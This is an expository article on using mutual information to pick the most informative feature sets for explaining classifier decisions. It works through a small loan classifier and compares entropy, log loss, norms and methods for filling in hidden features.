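# Choosing the most informative features: mutual information in explanations of classifiers

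## Classifiers, features and how information is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. It might classify a photograph as "cat" or "dog", or a loan application as "grant" or "refuse". Features are the parts of an input, such as pixels, words or entries on a form. A neural network can combine thousands of features in ways that nobody can follow step by step, so a person who has to accept a decision, or answer for it, may ask what it was based on. A common way to explain the decision is to identify a few features that are most informative about it, such as a patch of pixels or four words of a text.

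Marking the part of a picture that shows a dog does not explain how the classifier used that part, which is why Wäldchen (2023), in *Interactive Classification 1*, places feature-based explanation at the lowest level of the reasoning process. Its advantage is that the informativeness of features can be defined exactly. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much a set of features reduces uncertainty about the classifier's output, so anyone can rank sets of features by calculation instead of by eye.

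### Explaining the model or explaining the world

People who ask which features matter may want different things. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four people. An engineer wants to know which features a model is sensitive to across all its inputs. A customer who was refused credit by a bank wants to know which features mattered in that one decision. A scientist who trains a model to predict a disease from gene activity wants a ranking of the genes, and a patient with a CT scan wants to know where the tumour is. The engineer and the customer are asking about the model itself, whereas the scientist and the patient are using it as a tool and would readily replace it with a better one.

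The engineer and the scientist can work with one set of features for all inputs, while the customer and the patient need a set chosen for their particular case. A single set makes little sense for images. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021) note in the conference version of the same paper that the wrinkles that reveal a person's age fall on different pixels in different photographs.

Their example of the gap between model and world is a model that predicts salaries from age, education, experience, gender and last salary. Last salary already contains most of the information in the other features, so the model may rely on it almost entirely. An explanation of the model should then name only last salary, which is useless to a researcher who wants to know what drives pay. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) illustrates the researcher's problem with a simulated drug response that depends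 on 40 of 1,000 genes. The aim is to recover those 40 genes, and the particular linear model used to find them is of no interest.

Explaining a classifier means finding features that are informative about its output, whether or not that output is correct. The output Y for a random input X may be a label f(X), which the input fully determines, or a label drawn from the class probabilities that many classifiers compute. The true label is not used, so a bank's classifier that rejects the wrong applicants can have just as informative an explanation as one that rejects the right ones. Readers easily forget this. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes the mistake in applied business research, where authors report a finding about how a prediction varies with a feature as a finding about the outcome, usually without noting the change.

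Even when an explanation is understood to be about the model, "important" is ambiguous. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish statistical, predictive, functional and causal senses of the word, and define an unimportant feature differently for each. Mutual information measures importance in the statistical sense, and it depends on how the inputs vary as well as on the classifier. Suppose a loan form lists both income and tax paid, and the classifier uses only income. Tax paid has no influence on the output, but it is informative because anyone who sees it can make a good guess at the decision.

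### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Let S be a feature set, the features that an explanation shows. X_S stands for their values in a random input, and x_S for their values in one particular input x. The starting point is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen a feature, its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ P(Y = y) log₂ P(Y = y), summing over the labels y.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. *Finding Informative Features* (2019), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, describes entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the answer. For a single yes-or-no outcome with unequal probabilities, this holds only in the long run, when each question covers many cases at once. An output that never changes has entropy 0. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, and n equally likely labels give log₂ n bits, the maximum for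 n labels.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the features in S:

H(Y | X_S) = Σ P(X_S = x_S) H(Y | X_S = x_S), summing over the possible values x_S.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average drop in uncertainty:

I(Y; X_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

The lecture notes use an example of 102 newspaper stories, 57 about art and 45 about music. The class here is the true topic rather than a classifier's output, but the arithmetic is the same. The uncertainty about the topic is initially 0.99 bits. The word "paint" occurs in 12 of the art stories and none of the music stories, so no uncertainty remains when it is present. When it is absent, 45 stories of each kind remain and the uncertainty is 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is 0.11 bits. This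 is low because "paint" identifies the topic with certainty but occurs in only 12 of the 102 stories.

The absence of "paint" thus leaves a reader slightly more uncertain than before. Other observations can increase uncertainty much more. If it rains one day in seven, the entropy of "rain today" is 0.59 bits, but if it rains on half of all cloudy days, seeing a cloudy sky raises the entropy to 1 bit. Although a single observation can increase entropy, the average entropy over all possible observations is never higher than it was before observing.

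One more quantity shows why. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same labels:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)].

The divergence is the average number of extra bits per label needed when a code for recording labels is designed for the distribution Q but the labels follow P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, expresses the mutual information I(Y; X_S) as the divergence of the joint distribution of Y and X_S from the distribution they would have if they were independent. Equivalently, it is the average, over the values x_S, of the divergence between the label probabilities after seeing x_S and those before. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and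 it is zero only when the features and the output are independent. Raskutti and colleagues note that demographic parity, a fairness criterion requiring a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information between the two.

### Adding features, and the most that they can tell

Adding a feature to S never lowers I(Y; X_S). This follows from the chain rule, which for a further feature j reads

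I(Y; X_S, X_j) = I(Y; X_S) + I(Y; X_j | X_S).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information that feature j adds once S is known. It is also an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, so it cannot be negative. The set of all features therefore scores at least as high as any other set, and the search for an informative set is trivial unless the set's size is limited to k.

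The information a feature adds to other features can differ greatly from the information it carries alone. In the newspaper stories, "art" carries 0.32 bits about the topic and "painting" 0.24, but together they carry only 0.43 because the words tend to occur in the same stories. Features can also carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately, as with the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits is 1. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, uses this function to show the advantage of mutual information over correlation, since each input bit has zero correlation with the output while the pair carries the full 1 bit. This advantage depends on scoring the two bits together. Each bit alone also has zero mutual information with the output, so a method that scored features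 one at a time would discard both.

The information that a set of features carries about the output Y is at most H(Y) − H(Y | X), because an uncertainty of H(Y | X) remains even when every feature is known. If the classifier is deterministic and returns a label f(X), knowing the whole input leaves no uncertainty, so the maximum is H(f(X)), the entropy of the label. If the label is drawn from class probabilities, the maximum can be much lower than the output's entropy. For example, a classifier that gives two classes equal probability on every input has an output entropy of 1 bit, and no feature can reduce it.

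### A classifier small enough to work out by hand

Catav and colleagues test the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among features, on a function of three binary features that also makes a good specimen here. Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent fair bits, and let

f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

A bank might lend to applicants who have a steady income (x1) and either savings (x2), a guarantor (x3) or both. Three of the eight possible inputs (110, 101 and 111) give the output 1. The entropy of the decision is therefore −(3/8) log₂(3/8) − (5/8) log₂(5/8) = 0.954 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of an even split.

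We start with the set {1}. If x1 is 0, the output is 0 and no uncertainty remains. If x1 is 1, the output is 1 in three cases out of four, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Each value of x1 occurs half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.4056 bits, and the mutual information is 0.9544 − 0.4056 = 0.549 bits, rounded to three places.

For {2}, if x2 is 1, the output equals x1 and its uncertainty is 1 bit. If x2 is 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x3 are both 1, which happens in one case in four, and its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.906 bits, so x2 carries only 0.049 bits of information about the output. By symmetry, so does x3.

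The calculation is easier for pairs of features. If x1 and x2 are known, the output is uncertain only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. This happens for a quarter of all inputs, and the output then equals x3, which is a fair bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits. If x2 and x3 are known, the output is certain only when both are 0. In the other three quarters of cases it equals x1, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits.

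| Feature set S | Uncertainty left, in bits | I(Y; X_S), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.954 | 0 |
| {1} | 0.406 | 0.549 |
| {2} or {3} | 0.906 | 0.049 |
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 0.250 | 0.704 |
| {2,3} | 0.750 | 0.204 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0.954 |

The contribution of x2 grows with the company it keeps. It adds 0.049 bits to nothing, 0.156 to {1}, and 0.25 to {1,3}.

The two readings of mutual information can differ on a single value of the same bit, x2. Observing x2 = 1 changes the probability of a loan from 3/8 to 1/2. The drop in entropy is −0.046 bits, because a probability of 1/2 is the most uncertain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier probability is +0.047 bits, because the probability changed. For x2 = 0, the figures are 0.143 and 0.051 bits. Both measures average 0.049 bits over the two values, so the choice between them doesn't affect I(Y; X_S), but it does affect the score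 of a single input.

### From building predictors to explaining decisions

Engineers used statistics to choose features long before anyone used them to explain a decision. Lewis (1962), in *The characteristic selection problem in recognition systems*, considered machines that could process fewer characteristics than a designer could think up. He showed that, in general, no single number for rating characteristics has all the properties one would want, and proposed one that has them in a wide range of situations. A letter-reading system using 13 characteristics selected in this way recognised 81.9% of letters.

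In 1994 Battiti stated the task in the form it still has: from n features, find the k that minimise the conditional entropy of the class or, equivalently, maximise the mutual information between the chosen features and the class. He wanted to shrink the input of a neural network before training it. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) lists 17 selection criteria from 1992 to 2011, most of them built by hand from information terms that reward relevance and penalise redundancy.

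They also gave a reason for using mutual information. If a model predicts labels Y from selected features X_S, its average log-loss on a large sample splits into three parts. The first measures how badly the model uses the features it has. The second is I(Y; hidden features | X_S), the information the features outside S would have added. The third is H(Y | X), which no choice of features or model can reduce. By the chain rule, minimizing the second part is the same as maximizing I(Y; X_S). The split also justifies working in two stages, first selecting the features and then building a classifier that uses them.

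An explanation selects features after the classifier has been built, and the classifier still takes every feature as input, including those the explanation leaves out. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied mutual information to this setting with a method called L2X, which takes Y from the model instead of from the true labels and lets the feature set change from one input to the next. A set that changes with the input can be smaller. In one of the paper's artificial data sets, the first feature determines, roughly by its sign, whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9. A single set for all inputs would need nine features, whereas five are enough for any one input.

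Recent papers continue both lines of work. *Hide&Seek* (2026) jointly trains a selector, which picks features for each input, and a predictor, which receives only those features. *MCIR* (2026) divides the information that a feature adds to a group of others, the last term of the chain rule, by the information in the enlarged group. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores the five top-ranked words or word pieces in a text by their mutual information with a yes-or-no label for the model's behaviour, divided by the entropy of that label. The paper uses five because people usually attend to only a few causes, and its findings held with three and nine. On the same scale, x1 alone accounts for 57% of the uncertainty about the three-bit classifier, and x1 and x2 together account for 74%.

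## Defining the most informative set of a given size

A set of features explains a decision well if someone who sees only those features can tell what the classifier returned. One way to make this exact is to compare the output on the whole input, f(x), with the output that such a person should expect. The best set of at most k features is the one that brings the two closest together:

S* = argmin ‖f(x) − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]‖, over all sets S with |S| ≤ k.

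Here |S| is the number of features in S, and E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] is the average output over inputs that share the visible values x_S. The double bars stand for a norm, which turns the difference between two lists of numbers into a single distance. If the classifier returns a label, f(x) is a list with a 1 for that label and a 0 for every other. The average output is then the list of label probabilities given x_S.

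*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a closely related definition, using terms from the theory of lossy data compression. It treats the visible features as a compressed description of the input. The distortion D(S) measures what the compression loses. It is half the expected squared change in the classifier's score when the features in S are kept and the others are drawn at random. The rate is the number of features kept, and the rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with a distortion of at most ε.

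The scores obtained by redrawing the hidden features can be far from the original score even when their average equals it. Suppose a classifier gives x a score of 0.5, and redrawing the hidden features changes the score to 0 half the time and to 1 the other half. The average score is still 0.5, so the set is perfect by the first definition, even though every redraw changes the score. The distortion of Macdonald and colleagues is 0.125, because it includes half the variance of the score as well as half the squared distance between the original score and the average.

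### The norm changes the answer

Researchers have measured the distance in several ways. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) leaves the measure open and gives the L2 norm as an example. *Zorro* (2021), a method for graph neural networks, scores a set by how often the prediction stays the same when everything outside the set is random. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta trained a network to play Connect Four with the colours of some pieces hidden. They explain a move with the small set of pieces that minimises the squared difference between the network's evaluations of the full board and the partly hidden one.

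These measures can give different best sets. Suppose a classifier with three labels returns the first label, so that f(x) = (1, 0, 0), and two sets of the same size, A and B, lead to different label probabilities. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Set | Label probabilities given x_S | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
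| A | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.566 |
| B | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | 0.90 | 0.551 |

A is better under L1 and B is better under L2. L2 squares the errors, so one large error counts for more than two small ones, and B has the lower L2 error because it divides its mistaken probability between two labels. Neither the classifier nor the input determines whether one large error should count for more.

With only two labels, this disagreement disappears because one label gains exactly the probability that the other loses, so every norm ranks the sets the same way. But if the definition averages distances instead of measuring the distance to an average, the ranking can depend on the choice of distance even for a single score. For example, one set might always leave the score 0.5 away from f(x), while another leaves it unchanged in 60% of cases and 1 away in the rest. The second set has the smaller average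 distance (0.4 versus 0.5), but the first has the smaller average squared distance (0.25 versus 0.4).

### Mutual information as the replacement

*Interactive Classification 1* proposes mutual information as a way to avoid "the arbitrariness of the norm":

S* = argmax I(f(X); X_S), over all sets S with |S| ≤ k.

This formula does not require a distance between outputs. Both of its terms, H(f(X)) and H(f(X) | X_S), depend only on how often each label occurs, overall and together with each combination of visible values. Suppose a bank's classifier can refuse an application, refer it to an officer or grant it, and the bank stores these outcomes as 1, 2 and 3. Storing them as 1, 2 and 10 would change the distances between outcomes but not the mutual information, which stays the same under any relabelling that keeps different outputs different. The same holds for relabelling feature values, so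 converting income from pounds to dollars makes no difference.

*Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) includes a theorem that I(Y; X_S) reaches its maximum, I(Y; X), if and only if the label probabilities given the visible features are the same as those given the whole input. A set that loses no information therefore gives the reader the same probabilities as the classifier, except for inputs that never occur.

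### One set, a selector, or a score for one input

Besides using different norms, the two definitions differ in that the distance-based one is about a single input x, whereas the mutual information is an average over all inputs. However, the conference tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal, 2025) presents both objectives for a given input x. Read literally, this makes the mutual information zero for every set of features, because a given input has a given output and there is no uncertainty to reduce.

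"The most informative set" can mean three things. It can be one set for all inputs, which is what the argmax above defines. For the three-bit loan classifier, f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the best single feature in this sense is x1 (steady income), so every applicant gets the same explanation. It can also be the set that a selector picks for each input, where we judge the selector by how informative its choices are on average. Or it can be the set with the best score for one particular input, regardless of other inputs.

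A score for one input needs something to take the place of the average. The obvious candidate is the entropy of the output given the particular values x_S. This is what *Interactive Classification 1* actually computes: its formula for the conditional entropy carries the notation of an average over inputs, but the sum that follows uses only the label probabilities at one x_S. The alternative is the log loss,

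log₂ [1 / P(f(X) = f(x) | X_S = x_S)],

which measures how surprising the actual output is to someone who sees only x_S. Consider an applicant with a steady income and savings but no guarantor, the input (1,1,0), who gets the loan. An explanation of one feature has three options:

| Feature shown | Probability of a loan | Entropy, in bits | Log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 (steady income) | 3/4 | 0.811 | 0.415 |
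| x2 = 1 (savings) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 = 0 (no guarantor) | 1/4 | 0.811 | 2 |

By entropy, {1} and {3} tie for best. But a reader who learns only that the applicant has no guarantor, which is {3}, will wrongly expect a refusal. Entropy misses this because it measures only how sure the reader is. Log loss separates the two sets clearly, at 0.415 bits for {1} and 2 bits for {3}. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier label probabilities, another natural score for a single input, only partly fixes this. It is 0.420 bits for {1}, 0.047 for {2} and 0.051 for {3}, so it breaks the tie but still ranks the misleading feature above the applicant's savings.

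The distance-based definition does not have this fault, because it compares the expected output with f(x). Replacing it with the entropy at one x_S removes the norm but also loses this comparison. Log loss keeps the comparison and, for a deterministic label, ranks sets exactly as precision does. Precision is the probability that an input sharing the visible values gets the same output as x.

Entropy and log loss can move in opposite directions. Learning about the applicant's savings makes the correct answer more probable but raises the entropy. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of how neurons encode stimuli, describes the same effect. When an unusual stimulus appears, weak early evidence of it increases the entropy while making the true stimulus more probable.

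Entropy and log loss are easy to confuse because, for a fixed set, they have the same average. Among inputs with x1 = 1, three quarters have a log loss of 0.415 bits and one quarter have a log loss of 2 bits, which averages to 0.811 bits, the entropy. Someone who wants one set for all inputs can therefore use either, but the choice matters when the set can vary with the input.

### Log loss as the length of a message

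Log loss can also be read as the length of a message that tells the classifier's output to someone who sees only x_S. The code with the shortest average message uses log₂(1/p) bits for an output of probability p, so probable outputs get short messages and improbable ones get long messages. (Fractions of a bit make sense when a single message covers many cases.) For the input (1,1,0), the message takes 1.415 bits if the receiver sees no features. Showing x1 shortens it to 0.415 bits. Showing x3 lengthens it to 2 bits, because a refusal becomes more probable and gets a shorter message.

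Chen and colleagues read their criterion for the selector L2X in this way: the best set for an input is the one that gives the shortest expected message. Their output is a label drawn from the model's class probabilities, so the criterion averages the message length over those probabilities:

Σ P(Y = y | X = x) log₂ [1 / P(Y = y | X_S = x_S)], summing over the labels y.

This sum equals the entropy of the label given the whole input plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the probabilities given x_S from the probabilities given x. The choice of S does not affect the entropy, so the best set is the one with the smallest divergence. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that puts many explanation methods into one framework, identifies this divergence as the quantity L2X is based on. It also shows that averaging the score over all inputs for a fixed set gives the mutual information between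 the features in that set and the model's output, up to a constant.

On the loan classifier, choosing the feature with the lowest log loss for each input gives {1} for seven of the eight inputs. The exception is (1,0,0), an applicant with a steady income who is refused for having neither savings nor a guarantor. Showing only the steady income would suggest that the loan was approved, so {2} or {3} is better. The average log loss falls from 0.406 bits, when everyone gets {1}, to 0.208 bits. Subtracting 0.208 bits from H(Y) gives 0.747 bits, more than the 0.704 bits of the best fixed pair, although each applicant sees only one feature.

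Chen and colleagues state a theorem that picking the best set for each input also solves the selector's average problem, but Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, found that its proof leaves out the information carried by the choice of features itself. Karner also measured how much more information sets chosen for each input give than the best fixed set, counting only what the features' values convey. He drew 1,000 random linear models for each of several combinations of model size and set size. The gain was at most about 0.5 to 0.7 bits, and it averaged 0.45 bits for models with eight features and sets of four. These models had independent inputs and used the same weights in every case. The gain is larger for a classifier that relies on different features in different cases.

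### Choosing k

Without a limit on size, the full set of features would always be the most informative. For the loan classifier, the best sets of one, two and three features carry 0.549, 0.704 and 0.954 bits. A larger k gives more information but a longer explanation, and mutual information does not determine how to balance the two. Chen and colleagues think the choice of k is best left to the user. *Explaining by Removing* cites psychological research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that named fewer causes, and a study in which longer explanations took more time and effort to understand.

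*Explaining by Removing* also distinguishes three ways existing methods set the size. Some fix k and maximise the information, as L2X does. Others fix the amount of information and find the smallest set that reaches it, which is also the idea behind R(ε). The rest maximise the information minus a penalty λ for each feature.

The three methods can lead to different explanations. For the loan classifier, {1,2} and {1,3} are the best sets with k = 2. Requiring 70% of the output's entropy also leads to one of these pairs, while requiring 90% leads to all three features. A penalty per feature never leads to a pair, because a pair's 0.704 bits are less than the average of the 0.549 bits for {1} and the 0.954 bits for the full set. The full set is best when the penalty is below about 0.203 bits per feature, {1} is best between 0.203 and 0.549 bits, and the empty set is best above that.

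The popular rule of adding features until the gain becomes small can stop too early. In the numbers above, the second feature adds 0.156 bits and the third adds 0.250, so someone who stopped because the second gain was small would miss the larger one. With the exclusive-or function, the first feature adds nothing, so the rule would select no features. It is safer to compute the best score for each k, up to the longest explanation a reader could use, and report all the scores.

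When explaining single decisions, k can vary between inputs. An applicant without a steady income is certain to be refused, so x1 alone brings the log loss to zero for half of all inputs. Each of the other four inputs needs two features: {1,2} or {1,3} for those who get a loan, and {2,3} for the applicant with income but no security. A limit on the log loss therefore gives complete explanations that average 1.5 features, whereas a fixed set would need all three.

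Ties are worth mentioning in the explanation. The definition does not favour {1,2} over {1,3}, and a program that prints only {1,2} gives the impression that feature 3 matters less than feature 2. *Explaining by Removing* similarly warns that a method that selects a set is liable to pick one of a group of correlated features and omit the rest, which may mislead users.

### Which choices remain

Mutual information removes the need for a norm, but using the logarithm is still an arbitrary choice. Log loss is one of several scoring rules, which are ways of grading a probability forecast against what happened, and another rule can favour a different set.

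The error rate is the most familiar alternative to mutual information. Suppose two labels are equally common. One feature determines the label in 40% of cases and is useless in the rest, so it carries 0.4 bits and leaves an error rate of 30%. Another feature indicates the correct label three times out of four. It carries only 0.189 bits, but its error rate is 25%. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (2014) says it is unfounded to claim that maximising mutual information minimises the error of the best possible classifier. It defends mutual information on the more modest ground that a higher value lowers both the upper and the lower bound on that error.

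One reason to prefer mutual information is that the error rate can stay the same even when features add information about the output. On the loan classifier, guessing without any features is wrong 3/8 of the time. Seeing both x2 and x3 does not lower this rate, even though an applicant who lacks both is certain to be refused. Adding x2 to x1 does not lower the error rate either.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a more general argument. For any loss function, they define the benefit of some information as the amount by which it lowers the smallest expected loss in predicting a label. They then require that the benefit never increase when the label is processed in a way that preserves its entire relationship to the information. If there are at least three possible labels, mutual information is the only measure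 of benefit that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

The requirement excludes, for example, scoring forecasts by the sum of squared errors over the labels. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for every refusal to choose between two differently worded letters. The coin has nothing to do with the applicant, so a steady income should be as informative about the three possible letters as about the two possible decisions. Mutual information is 0.549 bits in both cases. With squared errors, the benefit is 0.281 for the decisions but 0.211 for the letters. Merging the two refusal letters would therefore increase the benefit without adding any knowledge about the applicant.

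This is a good answer for classifiers with three or more labels, but it does not cover classifiers with two, such as the one that grants or refuses loans. Jiao and colleagues prove that with two labels a family of measures meets the requirement, one for each symmetric convex function of the two probabilities, including those based on squared error and on the error rate. Using log loss with two labels therefore needs another justification, such as its meaning as a message length. The theorem is also about average benefit and does not by itself determine how to score a single input.

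The definition must also specify what counts as the output. Suppose a classifier assigns "grant" a probability of 0.9 when a certain bit of a loan application is 1 and 0.6 when it is 0, and each value occurs half the time. If the output is the more probable label, it is always "grant", so the bit carries no information. If the output is a label drawn from the probabilities, the bit carries 0.091 bits. If the output is the probability itself, the bit determines it and carries 1 bit. All three values are correct, but for different questions: what determines the more probable label, what changes the odds of each label, and what determines the exact probability.

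Scores that can take any value in a range cause a further problem, because the mutual information may be infinite. Karner illustrates this with a linear model whose inputs are independent and normally distributed. A set of features that accounts for 75% of the output's variance carries 1 bit, and a set that accounts for 93.75% carries 2 bits. A set needs more than 99.6% to carry 4 bits, and at 100% the information is infinite, since specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. We can still rank sets that leave some uncertainty, but all sets that determine the output tie at infinity, and it makes no sense to ask for 90% of an infinite total. Using labels avoids the problem, because a choice among n labels carries at most log₂ n bits. Drawing the label from the class probabilities also keeps the information finite, and still takes account of the scores.

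The most informative set also depends on the distribution of the inputs. In the loan example, half of all applicants have a steady income. If 95% had one, x1 would carry 0.095 bits, while x2 and x3 would carry 0.223 bits each, so the most informative feature would change even though the classifier had not. This dependence is reasonable for explaining what separates the applicants the bank sees, but it is a drawback for describing the classifier's mechanism. The distance-based definition has no advantage here, because it also averages over hidden features and needs a distribution for them.

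Finally, the effect of the size limit k depends on how people divide the input into features, although mutual information does not depend on how they write each feature's values. If the loan form had a single entry for security, recording both savings and guarantor, two features would carry the full 0.954 bits instead of 0.704. An image might be divided into pixels, patches or whole objects, and a limit of ten means something different in each case.

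*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) treats this freedom as an advantage. It adapts the representation of the data to the subject and the question, and applies the method to images, audio signals and maps of radio coverage. A doctor looking at a scan may want regions and an engineer looking for a faulty sensor may want single pixels, but both can use the same definition as long as the explanation states which units it counts.

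## Deciding what stands in for the hidden features

The information values for the loan classifier, f(x) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), were easy to compute because each bit was a fair coin toss whatever the other two were. Features in real data depend on one another, so someone has to find out how the hidden features vary among inputs that share the visible values x_S. The probability of an output given x_S is an average over all the ways to complete the input:

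P(Y = y | X_S = x_S) = Σ P(hidden features = h | X_S = x_S) · P(Y = y | x_S and h), where the sum is over the possible values h of the hidden features.

Anyone who can run the classifier can obtain the last factor. The factor before it is the conditional distribution of the hidden features, which depends on the world, not on the classifier. An applicant with a steady income gets a loan with probability 3/4 if having savings and having a guarantor are independent fair coin tosses. If nine in ten applicants with a steady income have savings, a guarantor or both, the same classifier gives a probability of 0.9. Entropy, log loss and precision all use this average, so switching between them does not remove the dependence on the distribution of the hidden features.

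A classifier is a function of a complete input, so it cannot run on the visible features alone. For example, f(1, ?, ?) has no value. Leaving a field blank does not help, because the computer stores the blank as some number, usually zero, and the classifier treats that number like any other.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, compute the average by sampling. They use an imputer, a model that fills in missing values, to complete the input many times, then average the classifier's probabilities over the completed inputs. They point out that the result is a valid probability of the class only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Calibration matters for explaining the world but not for explaining the classifier's output.

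### Ways to complete an input

A fixed baseline puts zero or the feature's mean in every hidden position. It requires the least computation, with one run of the classifier per feature set, and always gives the same result. It also suits questions with a natural point of comparison, such as how an application differs from an empty one. But zero is rarely neutral. If the loan form shows only a steady income, zeros in the other two fields mean that the applicant has neither savings nor a guarantor, and the classifier refuses the loan. Ones in those fields would lead it to grant the loan. The mean is 0.5, which no form can contain. A single completion also gives a single output, so a probability of 3/4 becomes a certain refusal or a certain loan.

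Images have no neutral value either. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven baselines on the image classifier ResNet50V2. Some moved the picture much further from normal photographs than others, and the classifier confidently assigned some of the baselines to a class, though they were supposed to contain no information. A fixed value also makes it easy for a selector to encode the output in the mask, which is one reason *Hide&Seek* uses random replacements.

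Drawing the hidden values at random from the data restores the uncertainty. One can take them all from a single randomly chosen record, which keeps their relations to each other but breaks their relations to the visible features. One can also draw each feature separately from its own distribution, which breaks both kinds of relation. Both methods need only a table of past inputs, and neither requires training another model. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations based on separate draws as the clearest, although separate draws make unrealistic inputs more common.

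*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives an example with house sizes and prices. If an explanation shows that a house is large and hides its price, drawing the price independently of the size produces many large houses with the prices of small ones. Researchers call these inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the region that real data occupy.

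A generative model avoids most of these combinations by learning how features occur together. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained one network to compress inputs into a few numbers and reconstruct the inputs from them, and another to predict those numbers from the visible features alone. Together, the networks can fill in the hidden features of any partial input. The same generator can be used for many classifiers trained on the same data, and people can check whether the completed inputs look plausible.

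Generators have the most trouble when little is visible, which is normal for a short explanation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests explanations by repainting the parts of an image they mark as important to show the classifier's second most likely class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. *Back to the Baseline* describes a different problem. The generator restored the same content after one explanation method removed random pixels and another removed a structured region, so the two methods got identical scores.

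Real records can replace a generator if enough of them share the visible values, though how many are enough is an estimation problem. Frye and colleagues did this with survey data on drug use, where the features were ten yes-or-no answers. For any visible answers, they drew a random respondent who had given the same ones, so every completed input was real. But ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 combinations, whereas *Interactive Classification 1* suggests that more than 20 pixels of an ImageNet photograph probably match no other photograph in the collection. For numerical features, one can give more weight to records that are closer to x_S, but the average then includes inputs that merely resemble the one to be explained.

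One can also skip the completion and train a predictor to match the classifier's output from inputs with randomly masked features. If training minimises squared error, the best possible predictor returns the average of f(X) given x_S. If it minimises log loss, the best possible predictor returns the label probabilities given x_S, which the mutual information requires. Neither case requires writing down the conditional distribution.

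Frye and colleagues compared three of these options by how well they recovered the classifier's probabilities from the visible features. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 with independent draws, 0.0257 with the generator and 0.0121 with the predictor. On the drug survey, the predictor's error was 0.0441, close to the 0.0436 from matching real respondents. The true conditional average gives the lowest possible error. Defenders of independent draws do not aim at that average, so this measure put independent draws at a disadvantage. The predictor also needed about a tenth as many runs as the generator for equally precise results.

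The predictor's drawback is that each new classifier needs its own. The predictor also has to do well on every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) consider the predictor harder to train than the original classifier.

### A cat that was not there and water that comes back

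Drawing the hidden features independently at random can create a feature that the input never had. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an entirely black image. The pixels selected for the explanation form the shape of a cat and stay black, while random noise fills the rest. The completed image therefore shows a black cat on a noisy background, and a classifier detects a cat.

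A program that searches for high-scoring sets can find such shapes without anyone intending it. *Interactive Classification 1* shows a mask that a program optimised to make a classifier return "bird" for a photograph of a bird. The mask cut the outline of a bird's head, looking left, out of the plain black wing. The class was correct, but the photograph had no head there. This happens because independent draws ignore the fact that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A realistic completion would surround black pixels with more black, and both the cat and the head would disappear.

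A generator can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them, and an explanation shows the ship and hides the water. A generator trained on photographs in which ships are always on water will fill the water back in. The classifier then returns "ship", so the ship's pixels appear highly informative even though the classifier ignores them. Replacing the water with random noise would have exposed the fault. Wäldchen and colleagues give another example, in which photographs of horses tend to carry a tag naming the image's source. A generator trained on them adds the tag whenever a horse is visible, which hides the fact that the classifier relies only on the tag.

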